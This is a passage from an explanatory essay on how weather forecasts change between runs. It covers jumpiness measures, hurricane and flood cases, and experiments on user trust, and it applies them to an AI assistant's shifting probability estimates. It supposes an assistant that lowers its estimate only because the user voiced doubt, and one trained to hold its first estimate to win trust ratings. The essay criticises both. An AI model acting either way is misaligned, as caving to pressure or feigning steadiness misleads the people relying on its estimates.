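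A 50 km shift matters more when both ensembles are tightly grouped, because the new forecast then contradicts the old one. In the bottom row, the mean doesn't change, but the forecast has become more definite.

When each forecast is a single number, divergence is the size of the revision. The mean divergence over a series is 25 points for stream A and 8.3 for stream B. A series can have a high mean divergence because it flip-flops or because it moves a long way in one direction. To isolate the flip-flops, the researchers divide the divergence between the first and last forecasts by the number of revisions, then subtract that from the mean divergence. The result, called the divergence index, is 25 − 25 ÷ 3 = 16.7 points for stream A and zero for stream B.

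An ensemble that never changes has a divergence of zero, just as a fixed forecast has a Flip-Flop Index of zero. Two very vague ensembles also have a low divergence, because they overlap heavily.

Richardson, Cloke and Pappenberger applied the measure to forecasts of large pressure patterns over the Atlantic and Europe, up to two weeks ahead. The largest jumps tended to occur 7 to 9 days before the date being forecast, probably because ensembles for later dates are too spread out to conflict clearly, while those for nearer dates have mostly settled. The researchers also warn that a flip-flop in a single index can hide a more complicated change in the weather pattern.

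### How far hurricane forecasts move

In a later study of Atlantic storms, Richardson and colleagues worked out how much change people should expect from one forecast to the next. They used 139 cases from the 2019 to 2021 hurricane seasons, each with at least six successive forecasts of a storm's position at a given time. The forecasts came from ECMWF, the Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). They measured how far each forecast lay to the left or right of the storm's actual path, the error that matters most for where a storm comes ashore.

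When a centre updated its forecast, the average position moved sideways by about 80 to 90 km for forecasts 120 hours ahead and about 50 km for forecasts 72 hours ahead. ECMWF's average error at 120 hours was around 175 km, so a normal update moved the forecast by about half its average error. People in a coastal town who see the predicted track shift by 80 km overnight therefore have no reason to think that anything has gone wrong.

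Of ECMWF's cases, Hurricane Laura in August 2020 had the jumpiest forecasts. From 22 to 24 August, they alternated between the western and central parts of the US Gulf coast, then settled slightly too far west. Laura's actual track lay at the eastern edge of the predicted range, and fell outside the range of one forecast made two days ahead.

The other two centres' forecasts for Laura didn't flip-flop in this way. In general, the cases where one centre's forecasts were jumpiest were ordinary for the others. Only one case was among the extreme flip-flops at two centres. If difficult weather or missing observations were the main cause, all three centres should have had trouble with the same storms. Richardson and colleagues think faults in a particular model or too few ensemble members are more likely explanations.

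NCEP's ensemble was clearly jumpier than the others until September 2020, when NCEP introduced a new model, increased the number of members from 21 to 31 and widened the spread, which had been too small. Afterwards, the researchers found no significant difference in jumpiness between the three centres. An unusually jumpy system may therefore have a fault that its developers can fix, even if jumpiness is a poor guide to any single forecast. For this reason, Richardson (2025) recommends in *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts* that weather centres measure consistency alongside accuracy and spread.

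### Jumpiness, spread and error

If jumpy forecasts were less accurate, people could use jumpiness as a warning sign. Zsótér and colleagues tested this on nine summer months of ECMWF forecasts. They grouped the forecasts by the number of consecutive jumps before them, from zero to three, and separately by spread. Errors grew clearly with spread but only slightly with the number of jumps.

The hurricane study found similar results. The table shows how strongly a new forecast's error correlated with the change since the previous forecast (the divergence) and with the new forecast's spread. A correlation of 1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means none.

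| Error compared with | 72 hours ahead | 84 hours | 96 hours | 108 hours |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| ECMWF: change | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| ECMWF: spread | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Met Office: change | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Met Office: spread | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| NCEP: change | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| NCEP: spread | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

Spread did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the Met Office at 108 hours, where the two were practically equal. Even the highest correlation for spread, 0.67, leaves more than half of the variation in error unexplained.

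Jumpiness seems more useful when measured over a whole series of forecasts. The mean divergence of a series had a correlation of between 0.54 and 0.67 with its average error, but that average includes the errors of the earliest forecasts. If the first forecast puts a storm 300 km from its true position and later ones move steadily closer, the series will have both large revisions and a large average error, even though the revisions were corrections. Nobody could have added up those revisions until the series was over. The divergence index, which picks out flip-flops, had correlations of between −0.30 and −0.01 with average error, so series with more flip-flops had slightly smaller errors, if anything.

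Another misleading correlation is the one between jumpiness and error in temperature forecasts for London's Heathrow airport, which the ECMWF guide reports rises towards 0.5 for forecasts made further ahead. *On forecast (in)consistency in a hydro-meteorological chain* (Pappenberger, Cloke and colleagues, 2011) argues that such correlations are a statistical artefact, and shows that completely useless forecasts would produce a correlation of 0.5.

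Call the latest forecast f, the previous one g and the outcome a. Suppose that all three are unrelated and have the same variance, v. The revision is f − g and the error is f − a. Both contain f, so they have a covariance of v. Each has a variance of 2v, so

correlation = v ÷ √(2v × 2v) = 0.5

If the latest forecast happens to be unusually high, it will probably be well above both the previous forecast and the outcome. Similarly, if an assistant made up a new number every time, its biggest revisions would tend to come with its biggest errors, but its previous estimate would still be no better than its latest one.

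Forecasts are sometimes jumpiest where they are best. *Skill and consistency of ECMWF forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone genesis* (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2025) examines how well ECMWF's ensemble predicts that a tropical cyclone will form. The ensemble gave a first sign at least seven days ahead for half of the cyclones that formed, but a strong signal often came less than three days ahead. It predicted cyclones in the eastern Atlantic two to three days earlier than elsewhere. Forecasts were jumpiest in the central and eastern Atlantic, and for cyclones whose first sign came early.

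This makes sense because a forecast that picks up a possible cyclone ten days ahead has many more chances to change than one that shows nothing until the last moment. If the owner's assistant recognised early that a port strike might delay the hubs, its estimate could rise and fall all week with the negotiations. An assistant that missed the strike would look steadier until the hubs failed to arrive.

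Spread can also fail badly in individual cases, because a small spread means a small error only on average. The ECMWF guide describes a series of forecasts for the temperature in Paris at midnight on 8 December 2016. About ten days ahead, the ensemble predicted around −2°C, give or take 3 or 4 degrees. Three days later it predicted about 6°C with a much wider range, and it then settled at around 4°C. The earlier ensemble had a small spread but was far from the later forecasts.

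New forecasts aren't always more accurate than the ones they replace. In forecasts of air pressure over northern Europe between October 2009 and September 2010, the older of two successive forecasts was more accurate about 15% of the time at two days ahead and about 40% of the time at six days ahead.

### Where steadiness comes from

The Australian forecasters were partly right about automated forecasts. The full 2019 paper on the *Flip-Flop Index* found that the bureau's manual forecasts were steadier than its automated ones for maximum temperature, but often less steady for the chance of rain.

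The bureau then looked at wind direction, which needs a slightly different formula because directions form a circle, so 350° and 10° are only 20° apart. The automated forecasts averaged several weather models and corrected them for known biases. For the official forecasts, a meteorologist chose which models to use and sometimes edited the result, for instance by strengthening a sea breeze.

Griffiths and colleagues compared official and automated forecasts at about 200 sites in southern Australia in the winter of 2020. In the last three days before the forecast date, the index exceeded 30° in 2.5% of official series and 0.5% of automated ones. The automated forecasts were also slightly more accurate over those days. From three to seven days ahead, the two were very similar in both respects. Partly because of these results, the bureau decided to rely more on automated forecasts.

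Averaging several models probably improved both accuracy and steadiness in this case, because it cancels some of the models' individual errors. But steadiness can also depend on the weather. In northern Australia, wind forecasts flip-flopped more in summer than in winter, and Griffiths and colleagues attributed this to the less stable summer climate, not to a difference in skill.

A model's forecasts can even be steady because the model is crude. Pappenberger and colleagues point out that weather models were more consistent 20 to 30 years before their paper, when the models were too coarse to respond to small differences in starting conditions. Making a modern model coarser would make its forecasts steadier but less accurate.

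Machine-learning weather models, which learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, face a similar trade-off. The German weather service has used one, AICON, for its regular forecasts since March 2026. In *AICON*, Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tried training the model on forecasts 24 hours ahead, a common way to improve accuracy at longer range. This reduced small-scale detail, so they trained it on single three-hour steps. If a model blurs details it can't predict, its forecasts will probably change less from one run to the next, so a low Flip-Flop Index could just mean that its maps are too smooth.

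### The Washington windstorm of October 2016

In October 2016, forecasters in Washington State had to decide how quickly to back down from a severe warning. On Wednesday 12 October, a US weather model predicted that an exceptionally deep storm would be a few hundred miles off the coast that Saturday, according to Seattle television station KIRO 7. Most other models showed the same. The first public warning went out that day (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020, *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*).

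On Thursday morning, the National Weather Service in Seattle gave a 1 in 3 chance that the centre of the storm would cross the Washington coast and cause a historic windstorm, and a 2 in 3 chance that it would pass further offshore. The University of Washington meteorologist Cliff Mass later quoted and praised these probabilities on his blog. Mass (2016) notes that a shift of only about 50 miles to the west would greatly reduce the winds in Seattle.

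Burgeno and Joslyn write that the chance of extreme winds was clearly falling by late Friday, but forecasters didn't immediately downgrade the public forecast. On Saturday the storm turned out to be smaller and further offshore than expected. It was windy, but the extreme winds never came, and critics in the region and across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

Gusts reached 60 to 70 miles per hour or more on the coast but mostly 30 to 50 inland. About 10,000 customers of one local utility lost power, according to HeraldNet. "We are not pleased about it either," the Seattle forecasters wrote, and asked people not to ignore future warnings. A commenter on Mass's blog complained about having cancelled a party.

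Thursday's forecast gave the milder outcome a probability of two thirds, and that outcome happened, so the forecast was not necessarily wrong. In *A Short Comment About the Storm*, Mass puts more blame on how forecasters and the media communicated the uncertainty than on the models. Many people seem to have heard about the worst case but not the odds.

The delay on Friday is harder to defend. Burgeno and Joslyn say the forecasters were trying to preserve trust by keeping their forecasts consistent. They may also have delayed out of caution, because cancelling a warning too early can lead to deaths. Whatever the reason, holding back a downgrade makes the next revision predictable. Suppose the forecasters' own probability of a historic storm had fallen from 33% to 10% on Friday night while the public figure stayed at 33%. People would have spent the night planning around a number the forecasters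 no longer believed, and the forecasters would have known it was about to fall.

### Curse or blessing

Pappenberger and colleagues considered whether inconsistent forecasts help or hurt people who issue flood warnings. Small changes in rainfall can push a river above or below a warning level, so flood forecasts can change sharply. In one example from the European Flood Alert System, the number of ensemble members above a high alert level on a given day changed by as many as 35 out of 51 between consecutive runs. If each member counts equally, the probability changed by 69 percentage points in 12 hours.

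The objection to inconsistent forecasts is mostly about how people respond to them. Flood forecasters worry that repeated false alarms will lead people to ignore a real one, and that missing a flood could be disastrous for the victims and for the forecasters' reputation. So they are often unwilling to change a warning on the basis of a single new forecast. A common rule of thumb is that warning levels may go up but not down until the danger has passed. Someone who reads such a warning as a probability will be misled, because the level doesn't fall when new forecasts show less danger.

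The European system issued an alert only when at least three forecasts in a row predicted that a river would exceed the critical level. If random variation put one forecast in five above that level, three independent forecasts would all be above it only 0.8% of the time. Successive weather forecasts are not independent, so the real benefit is smaller, but the rule still reduced false alarms while missing few additional floods. It also made the system predict floods too rarely. Because a new forecast came every 12 hours, the rule delayed each alert by at least a day after the first sign of danger.

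Pappenberger and colleagues also see advantages in inconsistency. A run of similar forecasts can give forecasters false confidence, so a sudden change catches them unprepared. Jumpy forecasts encourage them to check the rest of the ensemble, earlier runs and other models. In a made-up example on the River Severn, successive forecasts predict a flood, then no flood, then a flood a day or two later, then none. A forecaster who followed each one would keep issuing and cancelling warnings. The researchers would instead warn early that a flood was possible within a period of several days, and narrow the dates later. Even so, they admit they would prefer forecasts with no inconsistency if they could choose.

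The ECMWF guide suggests that forecasters move only part of the way towards a surprising new forecast. Its reason is to keep customers' confidence, and it says that always following the latest forecast gives the smallest error in the long run. But for a training exercise in which students had to make one forecast from a series of earlier ones, the guide rates a weighted average, with the most weight on the latest forecast, as more efficient than the latest forecast alone. Both could be right, because the latest forecast may be the best single forecast, while averaging it with earlier ones removes some of the random error.

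Marchal, Bouttier and Nuissier (2025) offer a more direct challenge in *Is considering (in)consistency between runs so useless for weather forecasting?* They studied the French weather service Météo-France's AROME ensemble, which produces new forecasts four times a day. They looked at the probability that 24-hour rainfall would exceed a warning level, as described in the related *On the usefulness of considering the run-to-run variability*. Probabilities that accounted for how long a risk had persisted from run to run were more reliable than those based on the latest run alone.

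Older ECMWF data from Volkel in the Netherlands suggest how this could happen. The guide gives results for three successive runs, each of which predicted either a wet day (more than 2 mm of rain) or a dry one. The table shows how often the day turned out wet:

| Two earlier runs, oldest first | Latest run predicted dry | Latest run predicted wet |
|--|--|--|
| Dry, dry | 6% | 36% |
| Wet, dry | 15% | 44% |
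| Dry, wet | 22% | 47% |
| Wet, wet | 30% | 74% |

The day was wet 44% of the time after the runs flip-flopped (wet, dry, wet) and 47% of the time after they changed only once (dry, wet, wet). With only 27 and 43 cases, that difference is too small to be meaningful. But when all three runs predicted rain, the day was wet 74% of the time, more than twice as often as when only the latest run predicted it.

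This doesn't contradict the finding that jumpiness is a poor guide to error. A single run that predicts "wet" gives no probability, and the two earlier runs help to supply one. Ensembles already provide probabilities, so it is more surprising that earlier runs improved the French forecasts. A sound forecast should make full use of past information, in which case older forecasts would add nothing. The French result suggests that each new ensemble left out some useful information, perhaps because it had a limited number of members.

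### What carries over to AI estimates

Asking an assistant the same question in several separate conversations works partly like an ensemble. If single answers have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 1 point. The owner could compare the average before and after the supplier's email. A rise from 40% to 41% could easily be noise, but a rise to 70% would be too large to explain that way.

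However, repeated runs only show that a change is too large to be random, not that it was justified. A message like "That sounds high to me" could lower all 20 answers just as evidence would, so someone still has to check what the new message contained.

Agreement among an assistant's answers also means something different from agreement among the forecasts in a weather ensemble. Weather centres choose an ensemble's starting conditions to reflect their uncertainty, and they check whether the spread of its forecasts matches the errors. In the hurricane study, ECMWF's spread and average error at 120 hours were both around 175 km. The variation in an assistant's answers needn't match its uncertainty. If asked 20 times whether a fair coin will land heads, it could correctly say 50% every time, but it could also say 95% just as consistently for a false claim. Copies of one model also share its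 faults, much as the forecasts in one centre's ensemble tend to jump together, so a different model may provide a better check.

The weather results give the owner little reason to trust stream B's final 65% more than stream A's just because stream B changed more smoothly. Steadiness may be even weaker evidence of accuracy for an AI assistant than for a weather model, because the assistant's previous answer is part of its input and its new answer may stay close to it for that reason alone.

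## How people respond to forecasts that change

Forecasters who hold back a revision, as those in Washington State did in October 2016, usually worry that people will stop trusting a forecast that keeps changing. Burgeno and Joslyn cite two studies that give this worry some basis. Falk and Zimmermann (2017) found that consumers see consistency between two estimates from one source as a sign of skill. In an experiment by Losee and Joslyn (2018), people trusted thunderstorm and snow forecasts more when successive forecasts agreed.

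But a forecaster who avoids changing a forecast may end up with a wrong one, which also reduces trust. Burgeno and Joslyn ran three experiments to find out whether changing a forecast or getting it wrong reduces trust more.

### The school-closure experiments

Psychology students at the University of Washington advised imaginary schools on whether to close for snow. They had to recommend closing if they expected at least 6 inches. For each of 24 storms, they saw a forecast on "Monday" and another on "Tuesday", both for Wednesday. After each forecast they estimated the snowfall and rated their trust in the forecast on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". They then gave their advice, learned how much snow had fallen, and rated their trust again. Good decisions earned a small cash bonus.

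The researchers varied consistency and accuracy independently. Tuesday's forecast repeated Monday's in half of the 16 main trials and changed in the rest. It matched the snowfall exactly in half of the main trials and was off by 2 inches in the rest, which always put it on the wrong side of the 6-inch line. The researchers included the other eight trials to hide the pattern.

This table shows average trust after participants learned the outcome. The examples give Monday's forecast, Tuesday's forecast and the actual snowfall in inches:

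| Forecast | Example | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Steady and accurate | 7, 7, 7 | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Changed and accurate | 7, 5, 5 | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Steady and wrong | 7, 7, 5 | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Changed and wrong | 7, 5, 7 (experiment 3 only) | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

In the first two experiments, the forecasts in the bottom row were wrong on both days.

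Burgeno and Joslyn express the differences as Cohen's d, which compares a difference with how much people's ratings vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|--|--|--|--|
| Participants analysed | 363 | 162 | 158 |
| Trust lost through a change | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Trust lost through an error | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Advantage of "changed and accurate" over "steady and wrong" | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |

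Errors reduced trust more than changes did in every experiment, but the gap narrowed. By the third experiment, a change lowered trust by 0.35 points on the six-point scale and an error lowered it by 0.45.

One reason may be that every change in the third experiment crossed the 6-inch line, so Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts called for opposite decisions. In the first two experiments, only half of the changes crossed it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the forecasts that changed and proved accurate used the same numbers in all three experiments, and the trust lost on those also grew, from 0.20 points in the first to 0.49 in the third.

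Burgeno and Joslyn found that participants trusted a changed forecast slightly less even before they learned whether it was right. This suggests that they were reacting to the change itself and not only to the error, since a forecast that changes must have been wrong on at least one of the two days. The drop in ratings was almost the same before the outcome (0.14, 0.19 and 0.32 points) as after it (0.14, 0.20 and 0.35). The reported effect sizes were smaller before the outcome (0.17, 0.24 and 0.39), probably because the researchers calculated them in a different way.

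This loss of trust didn't grow much from trial to trial. Each fictional weather service either repeated its forecasts in all six consecutive trials or changed them in all six, so participants had a chance to form an opinion of it. But trust rose or fell significantly over the six trials in only one of the 24 blocks.

### Updating or standing firm

Suppose a forecaster predicts 7 inches on Monday, and new data on Tuesday point to 5. The forecaster can update the forecast to 5 or stick with 7, which will be consistent but wrong if 5 inches fall. Burgeno and Joslyn consider this the choice forecasters face most often. Updating earned more trust in all three of their experiments, by 0.29, 0.19 and 0.10 points, although the last difference could easily be due to chance. They conclude that forecasters shouldn't sacrifice accuracy for consistency.

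The comparison assumes that the new data are right, which the forecaster can't know on Tuesday. The third experiment also included the opposite case, where 7 inches fall after all. A forecaster who had updated then got a trust rating of 2.89, and one who had stood firm got 3.70. If r is the chance that the new data are right, updating changes average trust by

0.10 × r − 0.81 × (1 − r)

This is positive only if r is above 89%, so a forecaster who cared only about these ratings would keep the original forecast unless the new data were very reliable. In the European air-pressure forecasts described earlier, the newer of two forecasts was better less than 89% of the time, even two days ahead.

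The 89% is a rough figure from one group of students, and real forecasts are rarely exactly right or off by exactly 2 inches. Still, the ratings alone don't show that forecasters should update. A better argument for updating is that people make better decisions with a more accurate forecast, even if they don't trust it more. This also applies to AI assistants. If designers aimed for high trust ratings, they might teach an assistant to stick to its first estimate.

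### How much weight the older forecast gets

Once a forecast had changed, participants mostly replaced the old one with the new one. Burgeno and Joslyn measured this by calculating how far people's own snowfall estimates moved for each extra inch in either forecast:

| | Monday's forecast | Tuesday's forecast |
|--|--|--|
| Experiment 1 | 0.11 inches | 0.83 inches |
| Experiment 2 | 0.04 inches | 0.85 inches |
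| Experiment 3 | 0.13 inches | 0.79 inches |

The researchers suggest that people may favor the newer forecast because they know from everyday life that newer weather forecasts are better, or because they learned this during the experiment. The design of the third experiment largely rules out the second explanation. When a forecast changed in its main trials, Monday's figure was right exactly as often as Tuesday's, so the outcomes gave participants no reason to prefer the newer one. The best guess was halfway between the two, but participants gave Tuesday's forecast about six times as much weight as Monday's, so they probably had the habit before the experiment.

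Assuming that a newer forecast is better informed is a good habit with weather forecasts, but it can mislead people using an AI assistant, whose newer estimate may not be based on any new information. When the assistant's estimate fell from 70% to 45% after the workshop owner said "That sounds high to me", someone with this habit would treat the 45% as better informed.

The older forecast still had some influence. In the first experiment, participants thought a wider range of snowfall was possible when the forecast had changed (3.53 inches on average) than when it hadn't (3.35 inches). In the second experiment, a change also affected participants' decisions. When Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, well below the threshold for closing schools, they closed schools 23% of the time if the forecast had changed since Monday and 9% of the time if it hadn't. When Tuesday's forecast was 7 inches, they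 closed schools 91% of the time after a change and 95% without one.

Burgeno and Joslyn describe this as greater caution. Greater uncertainty would explain both differences. Someone who is less sure of a 4-inch forecast will find 6 inches more plausible, and someone who is less sure of a 7-inch forecast will find 5 inches more plausible. The shift towards closing was bigger, perhaps because leaving a school open in deep snow carried the larger penalty. The evidence for more closures overall is weaker. These figures come only from trials with forecasts of 4 or 7 inches, and the increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included all the trials.

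### An experiment where changes raised trust

Those forecasts were artificial and changed by no more than 2 inches. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, repeated the task with forecasts for a real snowstorm that hit the eastern United States on 9 February 2017. They analysed the answers of 398 students, each of whom advised 130 schools. Half saw only the predicted snowfall, and the other half also saw the probability of at least 6 inches.

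Nearly all the original forecasts that changed had gone up, so the researchers reversed the order of 19 pairs to create more falls. That left 64 steady pairs, 40 that rose and 26 that fell, with changes of up to 8 inches. The researchers also altered some of the probabilities to make them well calibrated.

The odds of a lower trust rating fell by about 7% for each inch by which the forecast changed, although the researchers had predicted that changes would lower trust again. A 3-inch change therefore reduced those odds by about 20%. For example, if 40% of people would have rated their trust in a steady forecast 3 or lower, about 35% would do so after a 3-inch change. Each inch of error, however, raised the odds of a lower rating by 15%.

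Part of the explanation may be that only 20% of the forecasts in this experiment were exactly right, compared with half of the main trials in the earlier ones. The researchers also estimated how the effect of a change varied with the size of the error. When Tuesday's forecast was exactly right, each inch of change raised the odds of a lower rating by about 6%, so changes reduced trust, as they had in 2020. At an error of 1 inch, changes made almost no difference. At an error of 4 inches, each inch of change lowered the odds of a lower rating by about 17%. But forecast error can't explain everything, because in 2020 changes slightly lowered trust even when the forecast was off by 2 inches.

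Burgeno and Joslyn suggest more broadly that a change warns people to expect uncertainty, so a later error seems less wrong. This fits the findings that changes helped most when errors were large and that each inch of change widened the range of snowfall participants thought possible by 0.62 inches. However, trust had already risen by about 5% per inch of change before participants learned the outcome, when there was no error to excuse.

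They also consider whether the rising forecasts were responsible. People may have expected a rise to continue, and trusted the forecast more when it did. They report that snowfall exceeded Tuesday's forecast in 72% of the rising cases. That figure is doubtful, because *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) gives it as 46 of 62 rising pairs, which is 74%, and the experiment had only 40 rising pairs. Burgeno's data from the first 2020 experiment also count against the idea. When a forecast changed and proved wrong, trust averaged 2.93 if the snowfall had continued the trend and 2.86 if it had gone against it, a difference that wasn't significant. Trust also rose before anyone knew the outcome, so the outcome can't explain that rise.

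A third possibility is that these changes mattered less to the decision. Only about a third of them crossed the 6-inch line, compared with half or more in the earlier experiments. If Monday's forecast is 9 inches and Tuesday's is 14, the school should close either way.

Larger changes also tended to come with heavier snow (the size of a change had a 0.67 correlation with the probability of at least 6 inches). The researchers asked participants how much they trusted a forecast to help them decide, and a forecast of 14 inches makes the decision easy. Their analysis of trust controlled for the size of the error and whether people saw a probability, but not for the amount of snow. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from forecasts that made the decision easier, which would also explain why the extra trust appeared before the outcome.

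The experiments differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference reversed the effect. The 2023 result shows that changing a forecast doesn't always reduce trust, but it's poor evidence that changes generally increase it.

### What probabilities added

Showing the probability of at least 6 inches helped more reliably. Average trust was 3.99 with the probability and 3.82 without it. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower rating by 13% when people saw the probability and by 17% when they didn't.

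Showing participants the probability also improved their decisions, though only a little. It saved them about 0.06 points per decision, in a game where they lost 2 points for closing a school. They closed more schools when closing was the better choice and fewer when it wasn't. Changes in the forecast, by contrast, led people to close more schools in general. This improved results mainly because 65% of participants' mistakes were leaving schools open when they should have closed them.

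Probabilities had made no difference in the first 2020 experiment, where half of the participants saw them. They ranged from 30% to 60%, but at least 6 inches fell half of the time regardless of the probability given. Burgeno suspects that this poor calibration removed the benefit, but had not expected participants to notice it over so few trials. If Burgeno is right, percentages in an AI assistant's answers will help people only if they are reasonably accurate. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so confirming this would require an experiment that varies only calibration.

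### Two forecasters who disagree

People treat two forecasts differently when they arrive at the same time from different sources. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn, in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, gave 349 students the same school-closure task, but showed them forecasts from two forecasters side by side. The forecasts either agreed or differed by 2 inches, with one above the 6-inch threshold and one below it.

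| | Forecasters agreed | Forecasters disagreed |
|--|--|--|
| Trust before the outcome (1 to 6) | 3.11 | 2.95 |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 6) | 3.27 | 2.93 |
| Range of snowfall thought possible | 2.71 inches | 3.18 inches |
| Schools closed | 57% | 63% |

Disagreement lowered people's confidence in their own decisions about twice as much as it lowered their trust in the forecast. After people learned the outcome, disagreement no longer had a significant overall effect on trust, but accuracy had a large one. Accurate forecasts got an average rating of 3.51 and inaccurate ones 2.40.

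When a forecaster was wrong, people trusted the forecast slightly more if the other forecaster had disagreed (2.49) than if both had made the same mistake (2.31). Su and colleagues think the disagreement had prepared people for an error. Burgeno and Joslyn later made a similar argument about forecasts that change.

When two forecasters disagreed, participants' snowfall estimates were typically within about a quarter of an inch of the average. If one predicted 5 inches and the other 7, people expected about 6. But when a forecast rose from 5 inches on Monday to 7 on Tuesday, they expected nearly 7.

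The same may happen with AI estimates. If the workshop owner saw two assistants' estimates of 45% and 65% side by side, the owner might settle on about 55% and feel unsure. If one assistant said 45% and then 65%, the owner would probably take 65% and mostly forget the first number. But if the estimate changed only because of random variation, the owner has the same information in both cases and would do better to average the numbers.

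### Expecting a revision to continue

People tend to expect a probability to keep moving in the direction of its last revision. Psychologists call this the trend effect. After a rise from 60% to 70%, for example, people tend to expect another rise.

Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *When probabilities change*, tested when people expect a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction. People still expected this after thinking about possible reasons for the revision, and even when the two probabilities came from different experts. But the effect disappeared when they also saw an earlier forecast that broke the trend, as in 70%, 60%, 70%. Burgeno and Joslyn note that Maglio and Polman (2016) also found that people expect trends to continue.

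If AI estimates have the same effect, the colleague who watched stream B climb from 40% to 50% to 60% would expect it to keep rising. The owner, who saw stream A go up, down and up again, would have no clear trend to follow.

This expectation is mistaken for a sound forecast, because the expected next value equals the present one. The next revision may still be more likely to go up than down, as when each day without a warning email from the supplier raises the estimate a little. Someone who expected a rise would then usually be right, but would be wrong to plan as though the probability had already risen. The workshop owner, for example, might skip a backup order because the estimate seems to be heading in the right direction.

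Nordhaus found that real forecasters often revise too slowly, so people who expected their forecasts to keep moving in the same direction would have been right on average. Experience with slow forecasters may be one reason people expect trends to continue. Whether that expectation helps with an AI assistant depends on how the assistant's estimates usually move, which nobody can tell from a single rise.

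The snow experiments show little sign of the trend effect. Burgeno checked how often participants' estimates went beyond Tuesday's forecast in the direction of the change. In the first 2020 experiment, 10% did after a rise and 12% after a fall. In the third, 4% and 8% did. On average, participants' estimates were slightly closer to Monday's forecast than Tuesday's forecast was. In the first experiment, Tuesday's forecasts averaged 6.25 inches after a rise, but participants expected 6.05.

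This doesn't necessarily contradict Hohle and Teigen, who asked about future forecasts rather than the outcome. People may expect tomorrow's forecast to be higher and still use today's number to estimate how much snow will fall. If so, the trend effect would matter most when people decide whether to wait for another update.

Hohle and Teigen also found that when an event happened, people judged a forecast that had dropped from 50% to 40% to be less accurate than a single forecast of 40%. The Brier score, where lower is better, doesn't support that judgement. Both final estimates score (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, but the earlier 50% scores 0.25, so the forecaster who revised averages 0.305. People may have been reacting to the forecaster's move in the wrong direction.

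This could discourage honest revisions. A forecaster who knows that people will judge a downgrade harshly may prefer to leave the number at 50%.

### From snow forecasts to AI conversations

All the school-closure experiments come from one university laboratory, and the participants were mostly students aged about 19. They had grown up with weather forecasts, so they knew why forecasts change. Burgeno thinks people may be less forgiving in unfamiliar situations, and recommends repeating the experiments with other storms and in fields such as medicine and finance. Few people know why an AI assistant's estimate has changed, so they may well react differently.

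The participants saw only two forecasts per storm, and a flip-flop needs at least three, so the experiments can't show how people would react to a stream like A, which reverses direction twice. Hohle and Teigen's study included a three-forecast sequence, but it shows only that people stop expecting a trend after a reversal.

Participants also learned the outcome almost immediately, up to 130 times in one session. An AI user may wait days to learn the outcome, or never learn it. Accuracy can build trust only when people find out about it, and until then they may rely more on how steady the numbers look. Changes also had only modest effects on the ratings participants gave before each outcome, which is some reassurance, but by then participants had usually seen how earlier forecasts turned out.

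Most of these trials used forecasts of snow amounts, and a forecast of 7 inches is clearly wrong when 5 fall. If an assistant lowers its estimate of on-time delivery from 70% to 45% and the hubs arrive late, the revision was in the right direction, but the late arrival doesn't prove either number right or wrong. The large penalty for errors in the snow experiments may therefore be smaller for probabilities. It was slightly smaller in 2023 when people saw a probability alongside the amount.

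The participants had no influence on the forecasts either. In a conversation with an AI assistant, the user's own remark may change the number. The user might like the assistant better for agreeing that 70% was too high, or trust it less for giving in so easily. We can't tell from the snow experiments which is more likely.

Changing advice may also cause more trouble than changing numbers. Burgeno and Joslyn cite interviews by Elder and colleagues (2007) with African Americans who had stayed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Conflicting evacuation orders had made the danger seem less serious and contributed to their decision to stay. In the snow experiments, however, inconsistency made people more careful. Real evacuations involve many other pressures, so the contrast may have several causes. But Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that people may tolerate a changed snowfall figure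 more readily than changed instructions.

An AI assistant often gives a probability and advice together. It might tell the owner to wait for the hubs when its estimate is 70%, then to order from another supplier when the estimate falls to 45%. The owner could accept the new number as an ordinary update and still be annoyed by the new advice, especially after turning down another supplier an hour earlier.

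## When to act on the current estimate and when to wait

The workshop owner is following the assistant's estimates to decide whether to order backup hubs from another supplier. How much a changing estimate helps depends on the price of a backup, the damage a late delivery would do, and whether the decision can wait.

Meteorologists analyse such choices with the cost-loss model. Suppose a backup order costs £200 and a late delivery without one costs £600 in lost work. If the chance of a late delivery is p, going without a backup costs p × £600 on average, so the backup is worth buying when

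p × 600 > 200, or p > 1/3

The decision threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Here that is about a 33% chance of lateness, so the owner should have a backup whenever the chance of on-time delivery is below about 67%. An owner who followed stream A (40%, 70%, 45%, 65%) would order a backup, cancel it and order it again. If a late delivery cost £2,000, the threshold would be a 10% chance of lateness, or a 90% chance of on-time delivery, and the owner would keep the backup throughout.

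*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) notes that studies of the economic value of weather forecasts often use this model. It simplifies by assuming that the probability is calibrated, that protection prevents the whole loss and that only the average cost matters. An owner who couldn't survive a £600 loss should buy a backup at a lower probability than the model suggests.

### What waiting is worth

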